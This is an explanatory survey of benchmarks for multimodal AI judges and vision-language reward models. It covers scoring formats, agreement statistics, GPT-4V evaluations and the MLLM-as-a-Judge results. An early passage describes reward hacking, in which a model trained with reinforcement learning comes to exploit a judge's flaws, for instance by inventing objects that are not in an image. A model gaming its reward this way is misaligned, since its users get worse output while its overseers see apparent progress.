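# Benchmarks for multimodal AI judges and vision-language reward models

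## What a multimodal judge does and how it is tested

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. It can answer questions about a photograph, caption a picture, read figures off a chart or work through a geometry problem from the diagram. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini models, and the openly published LLaVA and Qwen-VL families. Researchers soon began using these models to evaluate what other models had written. A vision-language model in that role is called a multimodal judge. It receives an image, a user's request and one or more candidate answers, and it returns a grade or a preference.

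Demand for judge models comes largely from the cost of human raters, who are also slow. A program can't replace them on many requests because there is no single right answer to look up. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered expert annotators $250 an hour for *Multimodal RewardBench*. A judge model can evaluate more responses than paid experts can, but its verdicts may be wrong. Since 2024, researchers have published a series of benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with known answers) that measure how often judges are wrong.

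### What judges are for

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) list the same three uses for a reliable judge. The most familiar is ranking models. Several models answer the same prompts, the judge grades or compares their answers, and the tally shows which model is ahead.

Developers can also use a judge to filter machine-generated training examples, keeping only the good ones. A judge can select among finished answers too. In Best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to one question and the user gets the one the judge rates highest, with no change to the model.

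The remaining use is reinforcement learning. The model in training generates answers, the judge's evaluation serves as the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. A judge whose output is used to train a model or select answers is called a reward model. When the reward model has learned from human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

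An undetected error in a judge does far more damage in training than in a one-off evaluation. Suppose a judge slightly overrates answers that mention plausible objects that are not in the picture, such as a second cup on a café table. In an evaluation, this produces a few wrong verdicts. The ranking barely changes if the competing systems invent objects about equally often, but it will be wrong if one system invents them much more than the others, and adding test cases will not fix it. Anyone who later finds the fault can rerun the evaluation with a better judge. Reinforcement learning, however, favors whatever raises the reward, so the model being trained will tend to invent such objects more often. This is usually called reward hacking, and it looks like progress because the recorded reward goes up.

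*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a second mechanism in language models. A reward model learns from a finite set of examples. With each update, the answers of the model being trained move further from those examples, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Even small changes of wording can shift its scores substantially. A judge that does well on answers from earlier models may therefore do badly on answers from a model trained on its rewards.

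### Scalar and generative reward models

Scalar reward models are one of the two main forms of reward model. To build one, developers take a pretrained vision-language model and replace the output layer that picks the next word with a layer that returns a single number. The resulting model takes the image, the prompt and one answer, and returns a score with no written explanation. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) describes a scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters.

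A generative reward model keeps its ordinary output layer and writes its verdict as text, usually after an analysis. Developers can train a model to do this, but any vision-language model can act as a generative judge if given a suitable prompt. That is why Yasunaga and colleagues tested only generative judges. Hybrid models first write a critique, which an added layer then converts into a number.

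The training data for a scalar model consist of preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen (the better) and one labelled rejected (the worse). Writing r for the score, the loss on one pair, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can be read here as the probability that the chosen answer is better. Say the model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, using the natural logarithm. If the model reverses the scores, the gap is −1.5, σ(−1.5) is about 0.18, and the loss rises to about 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. Training pushes the gap up with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), which is about 0.82 for the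 wrongly ordered pair and only 0.18 for the correctly ordered one.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so a single score has no fixed meaning, and raw scores from different reward models are not comparable.

Which form is better depends on the task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained several types on the same data and tested them on two of the benchmarks below. On coding pairs from Multimodal RewardBench, their plain scalar model picked the better answer 49.3% of the time, about chance, while a generative model that reasons at length before its verdict reached 79.6%. The same generative model scored only 57.4% before an extra stage of reinforcement learning, so writing out its reasoning does not explain the whole gap. Across the three categories of VL-RewardBench, the scalar model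 did better, averaging 75.6% against 71.4% for the generative one. Zhang and colleagues chose the scalar form mainly because it is simpler and needs less compute in a reinforcement learning loop, where the reward model has to score every answer that the model in training produces.

### One test item, from prompt to mark

Most of the benchmarks also use the preference pair as their test item. Each pair consists of an image, a text prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In a benchmark, the label marks the answer the judge should prefer and is hidden from the judge.

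One item from Multimodal RewardBench pairs a photograph of an intersection with traffic lights with a question about how many directions a car stopped at the light could go when it turns green. The chosen answer gives three directions, straight ahead, left and right, and points to a sign with three arrows that hangs between the two red signals. The rejected answer is one sentence saying that the car can go in two directions.

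The judge receives the photograph, the question and both answers, labelled A and B in an order that Yasunaga and colleagues shuffled when they built the benchmark. Its instructions are to compare the answers impartially, explain itself briefly, and not be influenced by the answers' order, their length or the assistants' names. It must finish with A or B in double square brackets, which a short program then reads. If the three-direction answer was labelled A, a verdict of A is worth one point and a verdict of B is worth none. A scalar reward model would score each answer in a separate pass, and the answer with the higher score would count as its choice.

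The explanation is not scored. In this item the chosen answer is nearly four times as long as the rejected one, so a judge that never looked at the sign and preferred the longer answer would score the same point as a judge that counted the arrows. Distinguishing the two takes many items, built so that the longer answer is not consistently the correct one, or a separate test that deliberately alters the answers or the image.

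### Accuracy, guessing and the macro average

Judge accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the judge picks the preferred answer. With two answers and no ties allowed, guessing gives 50%, so a judge at 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Hu and colleagues present every pair in both orders and count both verdicts, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%.

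A score clearly below 50% means that something biases the judge towards the wrong answers, and several models score this low on some categories. A score slightly below 50% may be due to chance, especially in a small sample. On 1,250 pairs, the size of VL-RewardBench, a judge that guesses at random will score within about 3 points of 50% in 95% of trials. On that benchmark's smallest category, which has 183 pairs, the range is about 7 points either way, so a 4-point difference between two judges is very weak evidence that one is better.

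Another difficulty is that categories differ in size. VL-RewardBench has 183 pairs on general requests, 749 on hallucination (answers that describe things which are not in the image) and 318 on reasoning, so overall accuracy mostly measures performance on hallucination. Li and colleagues instead recommend the macro average, which is the unweighted mean of the category accuracies. They report that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 49.1% on general requests, 67.6% on hallucination and 70.5% on reasoning. Its macro average is (49.1 + 67.6 + 70.5) / 3 = 62.4%, compared with an overall accuracy of 65.8%.

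The choice between overall accuracy and macro average can change how models rank on VL-RewardBench. The scalar model in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* is open and much smaller than GPT-4o. Both had an overall accuracy of 65.8%, but the scalar model's macro average was 70.0%, more than 7 points above GPT-4o's. The macro average gives the 183 general requests as much weight as the 749 hallucination pairs. A reported "accuracy on VL-RewardBench" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

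### What came before

Before vision-language judges existed, researchers spent years scoring a machine's caption by the words it shared with human-written captions of the same image. BLEU and ROUGE are the best-known measures of this kind. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) point out in *CLIPScore* that such measures penalize good captions that use new words and reward almost any caption that uses familiar ones. These measures also require people to write captions for each image.

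CLIPScore doesn't use reference captions. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions, converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers, or vectors, which point in similar directions when the image and text match. The score is 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, or zero if the cosine is negative. Observed cosines run from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches them to a scale from 0 to 1. On one standard set of expert caption ratings, CLIPScore's correlation with the human grades was 51.2, where 100 is perfect agreement, compared with 30.8 for a common version of BLEU.

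CLIPScore is weaker on more complicated texts. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, point out that CLIP can treat a text as a bag of words and so confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. They tested CLIPScore on Winoground, where each case has two images and two captions to match up. It got 7.8% of cases entirely right, compared with 16.7% for random choice and 85.5% for people. A more basic limit is that CLIPScore's formula takes an image and a text but has no place for a question. For the traffic-light item, it could measure how well each answer matches the photograph, but not whether either one answers what the user asked.

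The idea of using a model as a judge came from work on text alone. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), to compare chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. They called the method LLM-as-a-judge and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *RewardBench* (2024) then introduced the standard form of test, a collection of prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer in chat, reasoning and safety. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that scores are about 20 points lower on average on its harder successor, *RewardBench 2*.

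Both ideas carried over to the multimodal benchmarks. Yasunaga and colleagues kept RewardBench's instructions to the judge and just added the images. The images make judging harder, and *MJ1* (2026) still describes multimodal judges as lagging behind text judges.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of the main benchmarks and covers grading and ranking as well as pairwise comparison. Later benchmarks added harder pairs, expert labels and generated images. *Omni-Reward* (2025) adds video, audio and 3D data, and *Lost in Translation* (2026) adds languages other than English. The benchmark sizes below are not all in the same unit, and the labels come from quite different groups of people.

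| Benchmark | Year | Size | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, by Chen and colleagues | 2024 | 4,414 image-instruction pairs, about 17,000 answers | Six of the authors |
| VL-RewardBench, by Li and colleagues | 2024 | 1,250 preference pairs | Existing preference datasets and GPT-4o drafts, with human checks on every label |
| Multimodal RewardBench, by Yasunaga and colleagues | 2025 | 5,211 preference pairs | Hired experts for most long answers, existing answer keys for the rest |
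| Omni-RewardBench, from *Omni-Reward* | 2025 | 3,725 preference pairs | Three annotators |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, by Hu and colleagues | 2025 | 4,000 preference pairs, 1,000 for each of four tasks | Three annotators per pair; for reasoning tasks, answer keys plus three annotators |
| Translated VL-RewardBench, from *Lost in Translation* | 2026 | VL-RewardBench in 25 languages | Labels of VL-RewardBench |

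## Agreement with human raters, and the first studies of GPT-4V

Most labels in the benchmarks above trace back to people who read the answers, so judge accuracy largely measures agreement with people. None of those benchmarks existed when OpenAI released GPT-4V in autumn 2023. To test it as a judge, researchers gave the same material to the model and to human raters and compared the results. Researchers still validate new judges this way, but they report agreement in several units that are easy to confuse.

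### Matching verdicts and Cohen's kappa

The simplest unit is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls it percentage agreement. Its weakness is that two raters who ignore the content will still match on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases where the two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if each rater gave verdicts at random but used each verdict as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

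Suppose a judge and a human rater each call half of the answers good. They would match by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of items, so a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If each instead calls 90% of the answers good, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the same raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

The closely related Scott's pi estimates chance agreement from the pooled verdicts of both raters. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and graded scales.

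Correcting for chance can reverse a comparison. In *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash and human raters marked 1,499 model outputs as correct or incorrect. The judge matched the humans slightly more often on videos (74.4%) than on audio clips (73.6%), but Scott's pi, which corrects for chance, is lower for video (0.31) than for audio (0.45). These figures imply that about three quarters of the video verdicts fell in one category, so the agreement expected by chance is 63% on video, compared with 52% on audio.

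### Correlation between scores

When both raters give grades on a long scale, exact matches are rare, so researchers report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how close the points lie to a straight line in a plot of the judge's scores against the human scores. Spearman's correlation first replaces each score with its rank, so only the order counts.

The two can differ a good deal. In *MC-Search* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and computer science PhDs scored the same 100 answers. For coherence the Pearson correlation was 0.61 and the Spearman correlation 0.82, so the judge ordered the answers much as the experts did but spaced them differently. For accuracy both were about 0.96. (The answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, so these figures do not show how it treats other models' work.)

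A constant offset doesn't change either correlation. A judge that scores every output 20 points higher than the humans do still correlates perfectly with them. The offset doesn't affect a ranking if it is the same for every system, but it may differ between systems. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) compared a GPT-4o judge with human graders on 120 outputs about scientific figures, from four models, on a 100-point scale. The judge's scores differed from the human scores by 9.4 points on average for Gemma 3 27B and by 25.6 points for GPT-5.2. Two humans who graded the same output differed by 7.6 points on average.

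The judge's ranking of the four models had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking, which means the two rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbouring models. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a random ranking of four models would score at least 0.80 one time in six.

### Ties lower the guessing line

A judge that guesses at random will agree with human raters 50% of the time if it must choose between A and B, but only a third of the time if it can also call a tie and picks each verdict equally often. Zheng and colleagues reported agreement with and without ties for their text-only judge. On the first turn of their test conversations, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of votes with ties included and 85% with ties left out. The experts agreed with one another on 63% and 81%. Comparing the 66% with a 50% baseline would make the judge look much worse than comparing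 it with the correct baseline of a third.

Leaving out ties cut the number of votes from 1,343 to 859 and removed the close calls, so the two versions differ in more than arithmetic. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, GPT-4 still rises from about 0.49 to 0.70 when ties are left out.

A 33% chance baseline can also make a judge look better than it is. If human raters call a tie on only 10% of the pairs, a judge that never calls a tie and picks between A and B at random will match them on 45%. A score of 45% on such a test is therefore no better than guessing, even though it is well above 33%.

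### How far people agree with one another

Human raters also disagree with each other, which limits what a judge's score can mean. The experts in the study by Zheng and colleagues agreed 81% of the time. If every pair has one right answer and raters err independently, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. Each rater would then be right about 89% of the time. A judge that never erred would match a single rater on 89% of pairs and the majority of three raters on about 97%. It could score higher against a single rater only by sharing some of that rater's mistakes.

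A judge can agree with humans more often than humans agree with one another and still be worse than the average human. GPT-4's 85% lies between the 81% for human pairs and the 89% for a perfect judge. The choice of reference also matters, because pooling several raters cancels some of their individual errors. *MMLongCite* (2025) found that its judge agreed more with the combined scores of three annotators than with any one of them.

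Human raters agree with one another much less when they grade images. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used ratings from ImagenHub, a collection of generated and edited images in which three people scored each image. On whether an edit matched the instruction, the raters' scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.42 with one another. GPT-4V's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the human scores, and the later GPT-4o's had 0.41, about as high as a fourth human's would have been. With ratings this noisy, researchers can identify a clearly bad judge more easily than they can tell which of two good judges is better.

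### GPT-4V on four tasks

Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran one of the first systematic comparisons in November 2023, in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*. They used two evaluation formats. In pointwise scoring, GPT-4V graded each candidate separately, usually out of 100, and the higher grade counted as the preference. In pairwise comparison, it saw both candidates and could call a tie. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the candidates the second time. A candidate won if GPT-4V chose it both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. If GPT-4V chose each candidate once, the result counted as a tie.

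| Task | Items | Match with human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Captions of images, each against a copy with a planted error | 100 | 95% in pairs, 86% from scores |
| Images generated from a text prompt, two per prompt | 70 | 52.9% in pairs, 51.4% from scores |
| Images edited on instruction | 30 | Pearson 0.43 for consistency with the instruction, 0.39 for realism |
| Restaurant and shop reviews with two to four photographs each | 50 | Pearson 0.83 |

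For the captions, Zhang and colleagues took 100 captioned images and made a faulty copy of each caption by changing an object's category, a colour, a place, a number or a position, or by dropping a detail. For example, the faulty caption for a still from the film *The Prince of Egypt* calls it "The Prince of China". GPT-4V gave the original caption 92 points and the faulty one 55.

The generated images were much harder to tell apart. The researchers took 20 prompts from ImagenHub and 50 from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of prompts by real users, and marked one of the two images for each prompt as better. They note that even an expert could need several minutes to identify the better image.

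Most of the gap between 95% and 53% is probably due to how obvious the differences were. A planted error contradicts the picture at one point that the judge can check, and the original caption is better by construction. Two generated images may each miss the prompt in several ways, so the rater has to weigh their faults against each other. GPT-4V did well when one image was plainly wrong. For the prompt "locust pudding", it gave the two images 98 and 66 points, and the human raters gave them 100 and 65. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern with text. GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

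GPT-4V's verdicts on the image pairs were also inconsistent. Swapping the order within a pair left 92% of its caption verdicts unchanged but only 51.5% of its image verdicts. Its pairwise verdicts matched the preferences implied by its scores on 91% of the captions and 41.4% of the image pairs.

Samples this small leave wide margins of error. For 95 matches out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 98%, using Wilson's method, which remains reliable near 0% and 100%. For the 86% result, it is 78% to 91%. The two intervals for the image pairs are roughly 41% to 64% and 40% to 63%. Both are above the 33% that Zhang and colleagues give as the rate expected from guessing, but both include 50%. If the human raters seldom called ties, choosing between the images at random might have done as well as GPT-4V. The interval for GPT-4V's agreement with itself, 31% to 53%, includes even the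 33% guessing rate.

The 30 edited images came from ImagenHub, where human raters barely correlate better with one another, so the correlations of about 0.4 are less weak than they look next to the 95%. They are also imprecise because the sample is so small. The interval around 0.43 runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, which includes the 0.26 that Ku and colleagues found when they tested GPT-4V on edits by eight models.

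GPT-4V and the human raters graded Google Maps reviews on whether the text described what the photographs showed. GPT-4V gave 40 points to a review that said only "great service" and "tasty dishes", and 95 to one that named a Margarita pizza and an IPA and came with photographs of pizza and beer. Such large differences between reviews make a high correlation easier to reach. The correlation of 0.83 also doesn't show that GPT-4V gave higher grades on average, 68.9 compared with 60.1 from the human raters.

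Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure, all with generated images:

- **Visual clarity.** Out of the 100 points for a generated image, 30 were for sharpness and the absence of visible flaws. GPT-4V gave all 30 to a picture of a cat and two dogs. The human raters gave 25 because two of the animals' faces were blurred. Over the whole set, the Spearman correlation with human clarity grades was only 0.10 for the better images and 0.19 for the worse ones, against about 0.58 for relevance to the prompt.
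- **Long prompts.** One user had asked for a shrine in a bamboo forest and added a video game, a string of artists' names and several rendering terms. GPT-4V gave the two images almost the same total, 86 and 88.
- **Specialist knowledge.** Another prompt asked for a view in the manner of Canaletto, the eighteenth-century painter of Venice. For relevance, the human raters gave the first image 35 of 40 points and the second 25. GPT-4V gave 30 and 35, and so preferred the image that was less like a Canaletto.

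These results all date from the first months of GPT-4V, and all but the clarity grades are single cases. They still show why one overall agreement figure is not enough, since users who need a judge for caption errors would draw the opposite conclusion from the same paper to those who need one for image sharpness.

### Criteria written for each question

Written criteria can give a judge the knowledge it needs to grade an answer. *MLLM-Bench* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides one to three criteria for each of 420 questions about images. One question is about the height of a woman standing between two basketball players, Yao Ming and Shaquille O'Neal. Its criteria identify the men and state that the answer should be between 165 and 175 centimetres.

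Four undergraduates then compared pairs of answers on 252 items, and GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4V, judged the same pairs. It agreed with the majority of the students on 88.0% of the items, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and with individual students on 76.9% to 86.6%. Because students could also decline to decide, random guessing would match them somewhat less than 50% of the time.

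Without the criteria, agreement with the majority fell to 82.8%. The judge that reached 88% therefore had much of the answer in its prompt, and its score does not predict how the same model will do on questions without written criteria.

Ge and colleagues also tested a text-only GPT-4, giving it a caption written by GPT-4 Turbo and a list of detected objects with their positions instead of the image. Without criteria, it matched the majority on 83.0% of the items, the same as GPT-4 Turbo with the image and no criteria. High agreement with people therefore doesn't prove that a judge used the image, at least on questions where a good caption contains most of the relevant information.

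Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AutoEval-Video*, took this further with 327 questions about videos. Their rules averaged about 300 words per question and included a description of the video. A second team wrote answers designed to fool the judge, and the annotators revised the rules until those attempts failed. With the rules in its prompt, text-only GPT-4 marked answers as right or wrong with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 94.9% to 97.5% for a human evaluator. The price was $28 per question, which is practical for a fixed test set but far too expensive for training, where new prompts keep arriving.

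### Web agents and the effect of a small sample

In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), two AI agents attempt the same task on live websites, such as comparing bus fares, and the user who set the task votes for one of them or for a tie. For 25 of the tasks, two models judged the same attempts from the agents' logs and animated recordings of the screen. GPT-4o agreed with the user on 68% of the tasks and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, on 58%.

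Anupam and colleagues conclude that models are well behind people here, but their human figures make this less clear. When they collected 165 new votes on the same tasks, the new majority matched the original user on only 63.2% of tasks, a lower rate than GPT-4o's. Pairs of human raters agreed 57.6% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about when to call a tie. With ties excluded, the new majority matched the original votes on every task, and pairs of raters agreed 83% of the time. Comparable figures for the two models would also exclude ties.

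The sample is also too small to separate the two models. With 25 tasks, the interval around 68% runs from about 48% to 83%, and the interval around 58% from 39% to 75%. The results may rest on only 19 tasks, because 63.2% can't come from 25 tasks but is 12 out of 19, and 13 and 11 out of 19 give 68% and 58%. If six tasks did drop out, GPT-4o led the new human majority by one task and led o4-mini by two.

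### Newer judges, and what "agrees with humans" can mean

Studies from 2026 use stronger judges and often larger samples, but their agreement figures vary as widely as those from 2023. A claim that a judge agrees with humans is still incomplete without the items, the raters and the level of agreement expected from guessing.

How well a judge agrees with human raters depends mostly on what it is asked to judge. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 applied a narrow criterion to 1,045 descriptions of visual puzzles, checking whether each correctly named the objects, the layout and the answer options. It agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.86. Patel and colleagues asked a broader question, whether an output was a correct response to an open-ended request, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 70.8% agreement. In a sample of outputs that the judge had passed and the humans had failed, most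 were edits that did not stay true to the original image or video, although the judge had been given the original. *SketchVLM* (2026) found a similar weakness in judging drawings on top of images. Its human annotators agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.84, weighted by the size of the disagreement) but only moderately with the judge, so human disagreement can't explain the gap. The judge could miss, for example, that a path drawn through a maze cut through a wall.

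Agreement also depends on who the raters are and what they know. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the judge applied written criteria that the humans never saw, and it passed an output only if every criterion was fully met. Some of the 29% disagreement therefore comes from the different grading methods. Ge and colleagues' judge reached 88% agreement with the majority of four students, but its agreement with the least typical student was 11 points lower.

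A lower agreement rate can be the better result if less agreement is expected by chance. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice flaws in what a user gives them. A panel of three judge models matched the human majority on 78% of 180 questions, only 7 points more than Gemini 3 Flash's 70.8%. But the panel's kappa was 0.71, close to the 0.76 among the human annotators, whereas Gemini 3 Flash had a Scott's pi of 0.41. The panel's figures imply that chance agreement was only about 24%, because the verdict had more than two possible values. After correcting for chance, 78% on that test is equivalent to about 85% on an evenly split choice between two options.

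A high agreement rate may also cover only a small part of the test. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) had two people compare 350 pairs of simple images made by language models, and they agreed on 247. Two small open judges, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, matched them on 82.4% and 76.7% of pairs. Those percentages exclude pairs on which the two people disagreed, or on which they or the judge picked no winner. That left 74 of the 350 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL and 60 for InternVL3.

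## Scoring, comparing and ranking

How often a judge agrees with people also depends on whether it scores one answer at a time, chooses between two, or ranks several. Chen and colleagues tested all three formats in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and concluded that vision-language models compare answers well but are much worse at scoring and ranking them. Their figures alone can't establish this, because the paper measures each format in a different unit. Later experiments that put scoring and comparing on one scale support the claim for many judges, with some clear exceptions.

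### The three formats and their costs

Besides pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison, the benchmark includes batch ranking, in which the judge sees all the answers at once and lists them from best to worst.

Scoring N answers takes N judgements. Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2, or twice as many if each pair appears in both orders. Eight answers therefore need 8 scores or 28 comparisons, and a hundred need 100 scores or 4,950 comparisons. Ranking them all at once takes a single judgement, but the prompt gets longer with every answer, and the number of possible orders grows from 24 for four answers to 40,320 for eight.

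There are ways to save on comparisons. A knockout tournament finds a winner in N − 1 of them. To rank many systems from a sample of comparisons, researchers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each system gets a rating R, chosen so that the formula

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

fits the observed wins as closely as possible. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, rank image-editing models this way.

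### How Chen and colleagues built their benchmark

The images come from 14 existing datasets, including captioned photographs, charts, mathematics problems, web pages, science questions and AI-generated pictures. Chen and colleagues took 300 images from each of 13 datasets and 214 from the other. They used the mathematics images twice, with and without a hint, so the 4,114 images made 4,414 image-instruction pairs.

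Four models answered each instruction. Two were always GPT-4V and Gemini. The other two were the open models LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM on the first ten datasets, and LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL-Max on the rest. After removing refusals and very short replies, the researchers had about 17,000 answers. They divided these into three non-overlapping groups, which gave 5,883 single answers to score, 8,256 pairs to compare and 1,470 sets to rank.

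Six of the authors labelled the material independently and were told to ignore an answer's length, its position and the name of the model. The researchers then tested eleven judges, prompting each to weigh relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and detail, and to analyse the answers before giving a verdict. The LLaVA models and CogVLM could not reliably produce the analysis and gave only a verdict, so the comparison between judges is not entirely even.

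### A different metric for each format

For scoring, Chen and colleagues report the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. For pairs, they report accuracy with and without ties. For rankings, they use normalized edit distance, which treats each ranking as a string of letters. It is the smallest number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the string, and it ranges from 0 (identical) to 1.

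In one example, four models read the year off a magazine cover. Gemini ranked their answers C, D, B, A, and GPT-4V ranked them C, B, A, D. Deleting the D from CDBA and adding it at the end gives CBAD. That is two edits on a string of four letters, so the normalized edit distance is 2/4 = 0.5.

Edit distance is a crude measure of ranking errors. Swapping the best answer with the worst is a far more serious mistake than swapping the two middle answers, but both take two edits. The measure also needs a baseline, such as the average normalized distance between a random ranking and the correct one, which is 0.66 for four answers across all 24 possible orders.

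### What the eleven judges scored

| Judge | Scoring (correlation) | Pairs with ties | Pairs without ties | Ranking (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 0.361 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.304 | 50.9% | 61.5% | 0.432 |
| Gemini Pro, later version | 0.157 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 0.480 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.225 | 38.4% | 50.4% | 0.597 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.160 | 45.4% | 55.8% | 0.552 |
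| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 0.128 | 46.2% | 56.2% | 0.536 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 0.184 | 46.0% | 64.8% | 0.501 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.170 | 43.8% | 64.4% | 0.486 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 0.123 | 47.2% | 59.8% | 0.581 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | −0.014 | 40.9% | 52.7% | 0.607 |
| CogVLM | 0.028 | 40.9% | 52.4% | could not rank |

GPT-4V came first in every format, but the order of the other judges depended on the format. LLaVA-1.5 13B was third at scoring but tenth at comparing without ties, where it did no better than guessing. Several of the weaker judges ranked answers only slightly better than chance.

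Ten of the fourteen dataset results behind LLaVA-1.6 13B's ranking figure are identical to its accuracies on pairs without ties, almost certainly because of a copying error. Gemini's averages leave out the AI-generated pictures, on which GPT-4V did best at comparing and ranking. Leaving them out of GPT-4V's average too raises its ranking distance from 0.361 to 0.383 and narrows its lead over Gemini by about a third.

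Results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. GPT-4V's scores correlated with human scores at 0.645 on charts but only 0.185 on web pages. Its ranking distance on web pages was 0.597, not far from that of a random ranking.

### Scores that cluster

One reason for the low correlations is that many judges used only part of the scale. Gemini, LLaVA and CogVLM mostly gave scores around 4 out of 5 and rarely gave a 1 or 2. About 80% of the scores from Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen-VL-Max were 4 or 5. GPT-4V spread its scores more evenly, much as the human raters did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the other models may have been trained on too few negative judgements.

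Scoring every answer too high by the same amount wouldn't lower a correlation, but giving good and bad answers the same score does. If a judge gives a 4 to 80% of all answers regardless of quality, 64% of random pairs will be tied at 4, so the scores are of little use for choosing between answers.

Judges' scores can also cluster at the bottom of the scale. *Order Matters* (Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score sequences of pictures, such as the steps of a recipe, many of which had wrong or misplaced pictures. Gemini gave 91% of the sequences a 1 or 2, whereas the human raters used the whole scale almost evenly. Judges therefore often use too narrow a range of scores, but whether those scores are high or low depends on the judge and the material.

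### Six repeats of the same question

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4V and Gemini the same items six times. They counted an item as consistent if more than half of the six verdicts were identical. GPT-4V was consistent on 67.5% of pairs, 61.1% of scores and 41.8% of rankings. Gemini's rates were 54.7%, 5.4% and 33.8%.

These percentages overstate the consistency of pair comparisons, because a pair has only three possible verdicts, while a score has five and a ranking of four answers has 24. A judge answering at random would pass on about 30% of pairs, 8% of scores and 0.1% of rankings. Correcting for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, gives GPT-4V 0.54 for pairs, 0.57 for scores and 0.42 for rankings. By this measure, its comparisons were no more consistent than its scores.

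Gemini's 5.4% on scores is lower than random scoring would produce, even though a judge that gives most answers a 4 should often repeat its scores. The figure may reflect an error or a different way of counting.

### Verdicts that people accept

The figures so far compare a judge with people who labelled the answers without seeing its verdict. In a second study, on ten of the datasets, Chen and colleagues showed people the judge's verdict and analysis and asked whether they agreed. They agreed with 79.3% of GPT-4V's comparisons, 69.9% of its scores and 62.1% of its rankings.

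Independent agreement is lower than these acceptance rates. On the same ten datasets, GPT-4V's comparisons matched the human labels 68.3% of the time, 11 points below the acceptance rate. A person who sees a reasonable argument for answer A may accept that verdict even if, judging alone, they would have chosen B or called a tie.

Acceptance rates also obscure differences between judges. On the nine datasets where Chen and colleagues tested both models, GPT-4V's scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with human scores, and Gemini's had 0.33. Yet people accepted 72% of GPT-4V's scores and 68% of Gemini's. Few people will object to a 4 for an answer they would have given a 3 or a 5, but a judge that gives almost everything a 4 provides little information.

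### Putting scores and comparisons on one scale

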